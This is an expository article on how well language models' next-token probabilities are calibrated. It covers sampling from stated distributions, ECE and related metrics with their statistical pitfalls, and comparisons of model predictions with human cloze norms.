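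In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that powerful frontier models could convert a provided random seed into draws from a target distribution, but failed to sample from that distribution directly. This again suggests that the models can work with the correct odds, even though their next-token probabilities don't match them.

### Is there a floor on randomness?

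If models favor particular answers even when asked for random ones, part of the concentration could be present whatever the prompt. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, looked for it with prompts that give a model almost nothing to work with, including empty strings, random characters and nonsense syllables. The study measures concentration as

1 − H / log V

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and V is the size of the vocabulary. The result is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token has all the probability. Three large models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, averaged about 0.30 on these prompts and 0.34 on meaningful text. Hryszko concludes that most of the concentration comes from the models' weights.

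Some words are much more common than others, so even a perfect predictor of text would score above zero with no context. A score above zero therefore does not by itself show miscalibration, and Hryszko did not calculate the score that ordinary word frequencies would give. Each run continued for about 500 tokens, so after the first few tokens the model was predicting from its own output. The three models were post-trained and compressed, and Hryszko did not compare them with their base versions.

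The spread of the scores raises a more serious doubt. Within a single run, the transformers' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.44. Numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.46, so the prediction at nearly every position would have to be either almost certain or almost uniform over more than 100,000 tokens. Near-uniform predictions should be very rare in generated text. Until someone repeats the measurement, 0.30 is weak evidence for any particular value of the floor.

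### When the user wants one answer

A good reply to many of these results is that a user who asks for one answer should get the best one, so a model isn't wrong to give it every time. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a question about a person's date of birth. Suppose one model answers "March 22, 1958" and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If no other date is more likely, both should give that date every time. Sometimes offering other dates would produce more mistakes, so a model should express its doubt in the wording of the answer.

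The reply also covers a single coin toss, because any one user who gets "heads" has received a valid result. Lovering and colleagues accept this, but argue that the harm appears over many users, for example if a model always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Simulated surveys have a similar problem. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions in the role of people with various backgrounds, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. In 57 percent of the pairings, all 50 answers were the same.

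However, the reply doesn't apply to every experiment. Lovering and colleagues instructed the post-trained models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the prompt, and Jang and colleagues stated the percentages they wanted. In those tests, neither group asked for the best single guess. The reply also doesn't justify favoring the less likely outcome, as GPT-4o mini did when it chose purple from bags with more white marbles.

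Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, for one toss of a coin described as landing heads 0.5 percent of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. The correct probability is 0.005, and a model that always picked the more likely side would give heads a probability of 0.

Where the reply succeeds, it is also a reason not to read the probabilities as confidence. If a model is right to give its best answer a probability near 1 whether that answer has a 60 or a 99 percent chance of being correct, a reader can't tell from the probability which chance applies. Wagner and Abend conclude that, of the common ways to use a model, only asking it to state probabilities explicitly aims to estimate how likely events are.

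Their coin argument concerns what an ideal responder would do. Real models may fall short of that ideal in a useful way, with probabilities that still track how often their answers are right. Finding out whether the probabilities do this requires measurement.

### Training models to match stated distributions

If models give the wrong odds because nothing in their training rewarded the right ones, further training should help. Arabi and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. Their method draws 64 answers to the same prompt and gives each answer the reward

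2 × (target probability − share of the other 63 answers that are the same)

For the coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, suppose 68 percent of the other answers are heads. An answer of "heads" then gets about 2 × (0.005 − 0.68), or −1.35, and "tails" gets about +1.35. Training makes "heads" rarer until its share approaches 0.5 percent.

After training, the model gave heads a probability of 0.041, which is still eight times the stated value but much closer to it than 0.678. Changing the temperature could not have brought heads below 0.5. On five families of distributions that the model had not seen in training, the method removed 36 percent of the error beyond what chance alone would produce. Choosing the best temperature separately for each target removed 19 percent.

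The original model had correctly named the distribution's type and parameters for at least 90 percent of the targets in five of the six families tested. Its 0.678 therefore seems to come more from failing to use the stated odds than from failing to read them. But its ability to work out the odds was also limited, since the probabilities it wrote out for each outcome were as far from the target as its draws were.

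In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from mathematical distributions. They used two training methods, one with the correct probability of each next token and one with only sample draws. Both typically reduced the error on new distributions by a factor of two to four.

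The effect carried over to requests with no stated distribution, such as asking for the name of a city. Before training, an average of only 2.3 first tokens covered 90 percent of Gemma 3 27B's probability on such requests. Training on the correct probabilities raised this average to 63, and the share of distinct answers among 100 attempts rose from 6 to 40 percent. Two small Llama models instead repeated themselves more often after training.

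In both studies, the training made models worse at other tasks. When Arabi and colleagues trained their model on survey answers and draws from an urn, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.1 percentage points. In the study by Baldelli and colleagues, scores on grade-school arithmetic problems fell substantially, possibly because the training used short answers without any working. Baldelli and colleagues note that when someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator is exact and takes less computation. They think the training is more useful for requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody can list all the valid answers in advance.

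## What calibration means and how it is computed

Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies over many predictions. Suppose a model gives " Paris" a probability of 0.99, and " Paris" comes next. That outcome would be unsurprising if the true rate were 0.99, 0.9 or 0.6, so a single prediction can't show whether its probability was right.

A test of calibration needs a set of prompts and a rule for what counts as the correct outcome. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* stresses that calibration depends on the prompts, so a model can be calibrated on encyclopedia articles and miscalibrated on trivia questions. The correct outcome can be the next token in a real text or the true answer to a question. If it is the next token, a model can be well calibrated even when it gives a high probability to a popular but false saying.

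### Definitions of calibration

The most common definition, confidence calibration, checks only the token that the model rates most likely. It requires that

P(top token comes next | top-token confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the share of correct predictions among those made with confidence c.

A model can meet this condition and still assign the wrong probabilities to particular tokens. Suppose its top-token confidence is 0.9 on each of 1,000 prompts. On 500 of them the top token is " Paris", which comes next 99 percent of the time, and on the other 500 it is " Lyon", which comes next 81 percent of the time. Overall, the top token is right 90 percent of the time, so the model is confidence-calibrated at 0.9, although its probabilities are too low for " Paris" and too high for " Lyon".

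Classwise calibration rules this out by checking every token k in the vocabulary separately:

P(next token is k | pₖ = q) = q

for every probability q, where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to k.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, proposed a definition for language models that they call full calibration. It concerns a token drawn at random from the model's distribution:

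P(drawn token comes next | its probability = q) = q

This pools predictions across the whole vocabulary. Of all the tokens that receive a probability of 0.05 at any position, 5 percent should come next. The model that is wrong about " Paris" and " Lyon" would count as calibrated at 0.9, because the two errors cancel when pooled.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead uses "full calibration" for a stricter condition, which Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, calls multi-class calibration. Among all prompts for which the model gives the same complete distribution, every token must come next exactly as often as the model predicts. A language model gives about 100,000 probabilities at each step and will hardly ever give the same complete distribution for two different prompts, so nobody can check this condition by counting.

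The choice between confidence calibration and the definition by Liu and colleagues matters less for predictable prompts. Two tokens can't both have a probability above 0.5, so any token above 0.5 is the top token, and the two definitions differ only at lower probabilities.

### Expected calibration error

A model rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

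ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, accuracyₘ is the share of the bin's predictions that were correct, and confidenceₘ is the mean confidence of all the bin's predictions. The table shows the calculation for an invented test of 1,000 next-token predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
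|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 72 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 96 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 364 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.038. More than half of that comes from the top bin, mainly because it holds 40 percent of the predictions. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) also describes maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.06 here.

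A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions fall on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. In this example, the points at 0.15 and 0.30 lie just above the diagonal, the point at 0.50 lies just below it, and the points at 0.70 and 0.96 lie further below. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the predictions came true less often than stated. The diagram shows the direction of the errors, which ECE discards. Wang's survey reverses the two sides in its description of the diagram. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces such diagrams back to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

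*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports an ECE between 0.004 and 0.006 for each of seven pretrained language models of different sizes. The paper used 21 bins and counted a prediction as correct if the top token was the actual next token. The reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely, with small deviations at very low and very high confidence.

The same work shows how much measured calibration depends on which outcome counts as correct. The researchers trained small "student" models to imitate the larger ones. Students that learned from a larger model's complete distribution were well calibrated against real text, but students that learned only from its top token were overconfident. When the researchers tested the same probabilities against the larger model's top token instead, the students trained on top tokens were calibrated and the others were underconfident.

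### Errors from binning

ECE depends on the number of bins and on which bin a boundary value goes in. Pavlovic gets an ECE of 0.104 for nine image classifications with five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.18 if a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes in the bin that ends at 0.70, and about 0.24 if it goes in the bin that starts there.

Errors within a bin can also cancel out. If half of the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.92 and are right 98 percent of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 92 percent of the time, the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The bin then contributes nothing to ECE, although the confidence in each half is off by 0.06.

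Small samples, by contrast, push ECE upward. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 0.95, the fraction that are correct will differ from 0.95 by about 0.017 on average, purely by chance. ECE counts gaps in both directions as positive, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of canceling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores resembled those of an image classifier. With 15 equal-width bins and samples of 200 predictions, ECE was systematically well above zero across a million simulations.

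Roelofs and colleagues found that binned ECE could be too high or too low for miscalibrated models, depending on the number of bins and the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased results than bins of equal width. Equal-count bins are useful for language models, whose predictions often fall in the top bin. With ten bins of equal width, a prediction at 0.91 shares a bin with one at 0.9999.

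No estimation method can remove the problem entirely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt an earlier proof that any estimator of ECE can be badly wrong on average for some pattern of outcomes, however large the sample. For the version of ECE that squares each gap, the worst-case error for a typical model is at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is any confidence in the range the model produces. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125. The error can be this large because accuracy could in principle jump up and down between neighboring confidence values, and a finite sample has too few repeated values to detect the jumps. Accuracy probably varies more smoothly in real models, but a guarantee has to assume some smoothness.

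Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the error of each by the error of the next:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the confidence and yᵢ is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 otherwise. For a calibrated model, neighboring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, neighboring errors there tend to be negative together and their products tend to be positive. On average, the result never exceeds the squared version of ECE.

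Smoothing is a more established alternative. Błasiok and Nakkiran object that ECE can jump when a model's probabilities barely change. Suppose that one of two equally common statements is always true and the other is always false. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives the true one 0.499 and the false one 0.501, each probability applies to only one statement, so the exact ECE becomes 0.501.

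Their measure, SmoothECE, replaces bins with a weighted average that gives more weight to predictions whose confidence is closer to the point being evaluated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method sets the width of this average equal to the resulting score, so users don't choose it. The review also warns that other measures have nearly the same name, so a report of "smooth ECE" should specify which one was used. On one set of predictions, Błasiok and Nakkiran got 0.161 with 15 bins and 0.138 with smoothing.

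The difference may often be small in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found in experiments that binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version, despite its possible jumps in theory. But smoothing doesn't help much near certainty. A SmoothECE of 0.01 means the method has averaged over confidence values about 0.01 apart, which blends predictions at 0.99 and 0.9999.

### Calibration across the whole vocabulary

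ECE uses only the top token's probability, but sampling can pick other tokens. Classwise ECE covers the other probabilities by computing a separate ECE for every token in the vocabulary and averaging the results. This works less well for a language model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens than for a classifier with ten categories.

Liu and colleagues counted how often each token in the vocabulary occurred in a test set of 5,000 sentences. Thirty percent never occurred, and another 41 percent occurred between one and ten times. If a token never occurs, its observed frequency is zero in every bin, whether its true rate is one in a million or one in a billion. Ten occurrences spread over several bins give only a rough estimate of a token's rate in each.

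Classwise ECE gives each token's result equal weight, so these unreliable results dominate the average. Its values are also misleadingly small. At every position the model's probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token comes next, so the gaps summed over all tokens can't exceed 2. Classwise ECE divides that sum by the vocabulary size, so with 100,000 tokens it can't exceed 0.00002, however poorly calibrated the model is.

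Full-ECE, the measure Liu and colleagues propose, puts all tokens into the same bins. If 1,000 different rare tokens each receive a probability of about 0.05 at a few positions, the measure checks whether 5 percent of those predictions came true, without needing a reliable frequency for any one token. Its formula looks like that of ECE:

Full-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

However, nₘ now counts every token at every position, while N still counts only positions. The weights therefore add up to the vocabulary size instead of 1, and the result is no longer an average gap. For each bin, the formula now gives the absolute difference between the fraction of positions where the actual next token had a probability in that bin and the total probability that the model gave to tokens in that bin, averaged over positions. The sum of these differences lies between 0 and 2.

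Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 at every position and is right 97 percent of the time, and all other tokens fall in the lowest bin. The top bin contributes |0.97 − 0.99| and the lowest contributes |0.03 − 0.01|, so Full-ECE is 0.04, while ECE for the same model is 0.02. A Full-ECE from one study is therefore not comparable to an ECE from another. Full-ECE also adds little on predictable prompts when the bins are wide, since nearly all the alternatives to the top token fall in a single bin.

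To test how much the number of bins affects each measure, Liu and colleagues computed Full-ECE and classwise ECE with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 bins on two GPT models. For each measure and model, they divided the standard deviation of the seven results by their mean. This ratio was 7.6 percent for Full-ECE and 40.9 percent for classwise ECE on the model with 2 billion parameters, and 8.4 and 44.9 percent on the model with 7 billion. Full-ECE therefore depends far less on the number of bins, which is an arbitrary choice, but this doesn't show that it is accurate.

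Liu and colleagues also computed Full-ECE, with ten bins, at successive stages in the training of Baichuan-2 7B, an open model, and found that it fell steadily. They present this as support for the measure, because a good measure should improve as a model does. Their argument assumes that calibration improves during pretraining. If one accepts Full-ECE on other grounds, the same curve is evidence that calibration does improve.

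### Why near-certain predictions are hard to test

Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9999 on every prompt in some group, but that token is correct at a rate of only 0.99. The model's probabilities imply one error in 10,000, and it makes one in 100. This hundredfold difference contributes a gap of only 0.0099 to ECE, less than chance alone typically produces in a bin of 100 predictions at 0.95.

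Log loss responds more strongly. Treating everything other than the top token as one alternative, a model that gave the correct 0.99 would have an average loss of

−0.99 × log 0.99 − 0.01 × log 0.01 ≈ 0.056

Replacing 0.99 with 0.9999 and 0.01 with 0.0001 inside the logarithms raises the loss by nearly two-thirds, to about 0.092. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. All three quantities are worse for the overconfident model, but the problem is obvious only in the log loss.

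Log loss measures more than calibration, though. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that such rules assess calibration together with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. A model's lower log loss may therefore come from better calibration or just from sharper forecasts.

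A more basic obstacle is the number of prompts needed. If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level. This follows from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small error rate r, which gives r ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. Showing that a language model's accuracy is at least 0.999 therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without an error, and showing that it is at least 0.9999 takes about 30,000.

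A model that is right exactly 99.9 percent of the time would usually fail that test, because it makes an average of three errors in 3,000 prompts and has only a 5 percent chance of making none. To check that 0.999 is calibrated, and not just a safe lower limit, a researcher has to estimate the error rate. The relative uncertainty of a count of k rare errors is about 1/√k, so an estimate good to within about 20 percent needs about 25 errors, which would take about 25,000 prompts at this error rate.

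Showing that a model is badly overconfident takes far fewer prompts. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9999 to its predictions but is right 99 percent of the time, it has about an 80 percent chance of making two or more errors on 300 prompts. A calibrated model would make that many errors less than once in 2,000 such tests. A small test can expose large errors in near-certain probabilities, but passing it is only weak evidence that a stated probability of 0.999 is accurate.

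The most direct summary for this range is the number of high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers the model gave with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. If the model is calibrated, the expected number is the sum of 1 − p over all predictions above the threshold. Comparing the expected and observed counts separately for 0.9 to 0.99, 0.99 to 0.999 and so on shows the hundredfold error, which a single bin from 0.9 to 1 would hide.

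These calculations assume independent trials and correct reference answers. There are only about 200 countries, so a test of capitals can't supply 3,000 independent facts, and rewording each question 15 times wouldn't add independent ones. An answer key with mistakes in 0.5 percent of its entries would produce about five times as many apparent errors as a model with a true error rate of 0.1 percent. Tests on running text avoid answer-key mistakes, because the correct next token is whatever the text contains, but positions within one document are still related. ECE can also mislead when people disagree about the right answer.

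### Averages that hide errors

Most tests combine easy and hard predictions. Suppose that 90 percent of tokens are easy and perfectly calibrated, and that the model gives the other 10 percent a confidence of 0.9 but gets only 60 percent of them right. The easy tokens add nothing to ECE and the hard ones add 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.6), so ECE is only 0.03. If the hard tokens are names and dates and the easy ones are punctuation and word endings, the low ECE mostly reflects tokens that matter little to readers.

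The ECEs of 0.004 to 0.006 in *Distillation Scaling Laws* therefore don't guarantee that the seven models were calibrated on any particular kind of token. A model that was overconfident by 0.1 on one token in 20 and perfectly calibrated on the rest would have an ECE of 0.005.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial data set with three groups of inputs. The stated probabilities were correct in one group, too low in another and too high in the third, with errors of one unit on the logit scale. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly calibrated, but separate diagrams for the groups showed large errors.

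Near certainty, underconfidence can cancel only a limited amount of overconfidence, because a prediction at 0.9 can't be underconfident by more than 0.1. At a stated probability of 0.9, lowering or raising the log-odds by one unit gives true rates of about 0.77 and 0.96. If these overconfident and underconfident groups and a calibrated group were equally common, the combined rate would be about 0.88. The overall gap would be 0.02, while the overconfident group would be off by 0.13.

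A researcher who suspects that a particular group of inputs has a different calibration error can test it separately. To find such groups without knowing them beforehand, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together and averaged the errors among neighbors. In the artificial data, the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. They also applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks. Hidden groups were common, but some combinations of model and benchmark showed mostly one uniform bias.

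### Selecting prompts by their outcomes

The way a researcher chooses predictable prompts can make a calibrated model appear miscalibrated. If a calibrated model has a top-token confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 prompts, its top token will be correct on about 900 of them. If the researcher keeps only those 900, perhaps because the other sentences don't look predictable, accuracy is 100 percent and the model appears underconfident by 0.1. Keeping only the other 100 would reduce accuracy to zero and make the same model appear overconfident by 0.9.

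Partial selection has a smaller effect. If someone removes half of the surprising endings as noise, 900 of the remaining 950 prompts end as expected. Accuracy is then about 0.947, and the calibrated model appears underconfident by almost 0.05.

Lerch and colleagues use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for the general problem that judging forecasters only by disasters that happened rewards those who always predict disaster. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes, they compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. Among roughly the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

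Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an everyday example. If a grocery item has very high sales one day, say 1,234 units, good forecasts for such days will usually average less than 1,234, because sales on many of those days were high partly by luck. Tichy recommends grouping the forecasts by predicted value instead and comparing each group with what happened, as a reliability diagram does.

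Researchers can legitimately select prompts by a property they can observe before the outcome, such as the form "The capital of X is", a length under ten tokens, or a model confidence above 0.99. If the mean confidence on the capital prompts is 0.9 and a large sample shows an accuracy of 0.8, the model is overconfident by 0.1 on that kind of prompt. Its overall calibration can still be perfect, because confidence calibration only requires errors to balance across all prompts with the same confidence.

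The researcher should still choose the groups before looking at the results. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 0.95 in each of 100 groups, the worst group will typically contain about 11 errors instead of the expected five. Reporting only that group would suggest overconfidence of 0.06 even though the model has none.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Suppose a model ignores the prompt and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. If " the" is the most common token and makes up 5 percent of the text, the model's top-token confidence is always 0.05 and it is right 5 percent of the time, so its ECE is zero. It also satisfies classwise calibration, because each token comes next exactly as often as the model predicts. But it ranks " the" first after every prompt, including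 "The capital of France is". *JUCAL* (2026) and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) both use a classifier of this kind to show that calibration doesn't imply accuracy.

Such a model also has no discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The table compares the word-frequency model with three invented models that each answer 80 percent of questions correctly.

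| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives overall word frequencies | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives every answer 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives right answers 0.7 and wrong answers 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Gives 0.95 on 800 questions (760 right) and 0.2 on 200 (40 right) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.875 |

The model that gives every answer a probability of 0.8 has a perfect ECE, but its probabilities don't help a user decide which answers to check. The model with an ECE of 0.34 would be ideal for this, because a threshold of 0.6 separates all its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the last row would be better for a user who needs to know the actual risk of an error.

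The first of these weaknesses makes ECE easy to game. *JUCAL* points out that replacing every top probability with the model's average accuracy lowers ECE without making the model more useful. Changing the temperature can also alter calibration without affecting accuracy under greedy decoding.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, if a model answers 99 percent of a set of predictable prompts correctly, assigning a confidence of 1.0 to every answer gives an ECE of 0.01. The AUROC is 0.5, which shows that these confidences don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC is hard to estimate on such prompts, because a test of 1,000 contains only about ten wrong answers.

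## How predictable a prompt is, and how models compare with human guessers

A prompt can be predictable for people but not for a language model, or the reverse. After "The mother was against swearing, calling it a", 86 percent of people wrote "sin", but GPT-4o's most frequent answer made up only 23 percent of its samples. After "The elite country club was luxurious and", GPT-4o answered "exclusive" 96 percent of the time, while only 26 percent of people wrote "expensive" and the rest gave a wide range of other words. *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?* (Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle, 2026) singles out these two sentences because they had the largest gaps in each direction, so the gap is smaller for most sentences.

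### Grounds of predictability

Besides the known facts, set phrases and repeated text described earlier, a continuation can be predictable because people agree on it or because a rule determines it.

| Ground | Prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | "The baby's face puckered when she ate something" | "sour" |
| Regularity in text | "He promised not to spill the" | "beans" |
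| A rule that fixes the answer | "347 + 586 =" | "933" |
| A single known fact | "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" | "Tupelo" |
| Repetition or memorized text | "When in the Course of human" | "events" |

A prompt is often predictable on one of these grounds but not another. Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) report in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* that 94 percent of people answered "sour" to the first prompt, yet no fact or rule requires that answer, since the baby could have eaten something salty. The sum has only one right answer, but few people would produce it without working it out, and this sum may be rare in text.

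The Elvis example comes from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). "Tupelo" is easy to predict for anyone who knows where Elvis was born, but many readers never learned this or have forgotten it. Models have an advantage on such prompts because they are trained on more text than people read and retain more of it. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. Oh and Linzen add that models can sometimes memorize a passage after a few exposures, so they can continue documents that few people know by heart.

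Models and people make different predictions when a prompt repeats itself, even when no outside knowledge is involved. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) took five passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row, one word at a time. At intervals, participants had to type the next word. For one passage, GPT-2's accuracy on each word correlated with people's accuracy at 0.87 on the first showing, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

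GPT-2 was nearly perfect after one exposure, whereas people improved slowly. This difference is better evidence than the falling correlation, because when a model is almost always right, its performance varies too little to correlate much with anything.

GPT-2 copies the passage using attention heads, the parts of the network that draw information from earlier positions. Some of them, called induction heads, give a large weight to whatever followed the current word last time. If the passage contains "waiting for the light to change", an induction head retrieves "to" when "light" appears again. Vaidya and colleagues added a bias toward recent words to the heads in one of GPT-2's 12 layers. This brought the model's accuracy on repeated passages closer to people's and barely changed its predictions the first time a passage was shown.

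### The cloze task

Psychologists usually measure how predictable text is for people by using the cloze task, in which participants supply a missing word. The share of participants who give a particular word is its cloze probability. To measure cloze probabilities, Peelle and colleagues removed the last word from 3,085 sentences and had 105 people complete each one, asking them for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response".

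After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43 percent of people wrote "hive", 19 percent "swarm" and 9 percent "bee". The answers had an entropy of 2.66 bits, compared with 0.48 bits for the sentence about the baby. As with models, these figures depend on which answers are counted as the same. The researchers merged "bee hive" with "beehive" but listed "beehive", at 4 percent, separately from "hive".

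Peelle and colleagues also distinguish how much a sentence constrains its ending from how predictable a particular ending is. "Refrigerator" is an unlikely ending both for "At night the woman shut the front window and locked the" and for "The woman enjoyed showing people her newly installed". The first sentence has an obvious ending, "door", but the second has none, so "refrigerator" is unlikely there because many other endings are also plausible.

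Cloze probabilities are coarse because most studies collect only 40 to 100 answers per sentence. A word that one person in 200 would give has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 100 answers, and an 82 percent chance of being absent from 40. If it is absent, its cloze probability is zero, even though it is a possible continuation. Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably telling two unlikely words apart would take many millions of participants.

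The same problem affects probabilities near 1. The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, a set of German norms, includes a sentence that means "At night, the streetlamp gives off bright", which all 201 respondents completed with "light". The true share of people who would answer "light" could still be as low as 0.985 at the 95 percent confidence level, so there are too few answers to determine whether a model should give the word a probability of 0.99 or 0.9999.

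Fewer answers are enough to estimate how much people's responses vary. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers to each sentence and tracked the entropy as they added answers one by one. They called the entropy stable once each additional answer changed it by less than 0.005 bits. Ninety percent of Peelle's English sentences met this criterion within 81 answers, and those with an entropy below 1 bit needed only 21 on average. An estimate that meets the criterion is leveling off, but it could still be too low. If entropy kept rising at just under the threshold, another 40 answers would add nearly 0.2 bits.

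A deeper problem, which more participants wouldn't solve, is that each person gives only one answer. Suppose everyone thinks "hive" is 60 percent likely and "swarm" 40 percent. "Hive" gets a cloze probability of 1 if they all name the more likely word, but 0.6 if they answer at random in proportion to their beliefs. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, point out that researchers usually assume all answers are random draws from a single distribution that everyone shares. A cloze probability of 0.6 could also mean that 60 percent of people are sure of one word and 40 percent are sure of another.

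### Pythia models on 3,085 sentences

Jacobs and Grobol compared Peelle's norms with the next-token probabilities of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best match came from a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on text with repeated documents removed. Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the cloze probabilities, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the other.

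The largest gaps were in the middle of the scale. The model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people gave. On average, its probabilities matched the human rates fairly well for words that everyone gave and for words that only one person in a hundred gave. Scoring only the first token of each word doesn't explain the gap, because it can only make the model's probability for a word too high.

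Jacobs and Grobol describe the gap as apparent miscalibration, but the participants knew they were supplying the last word of a sentence, whereas a base model predicts the next token whether or not the sentence ends there. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the five most likely tokens for Pythia 160M included "new", and those for GPT-2 included "black" and "bad". All three are reasonable if the sentence continues, and any probability they receive leaves less for "hive". The gap would also arise if participants tended to name their best guess, because the most popular word's share of answers would then exceed the probability that people privately give it.

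Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words people had given for each sentence, to allow for the difference in possible answers. They report that the model still gave most of these words too little probability, and perhaps slightly too much to the most popular ones. Because the human shares also add up to 1, the model can't be too low on every answer, and the remaining difference is in how it divides probability among them.

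Larger models ranked people's answers more accurately, as did models trained on deduplicated text. Longer training helped less and less, and the match with people's answers declined slightly at the end. Scores from a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, had a correlation of 0.57 with those of Pythia 70M, 0.44 with those of Pythia 2.8B, and only 0.18 with human answers. Larger models seem to depend less on which words commonly appear side by side, which may partly explain why they match people better.

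Other studies of small models found similar results. Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia gave people's answers too little probability. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested three small models on the same norms and got a correlation of at most 0.45, with weaker agreement on rare answers, which they attribute partly to the small number of human responses. *Context-based facilitation of semantic access follows both logarithmic and linear functions* reports a higher correlation for GPT-2, 0.72, but only for the expected endings of sentences. The largest discrepancies in that study were also for words that most people gave but to which the model did not give a high probability.

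### Human guesses in running text

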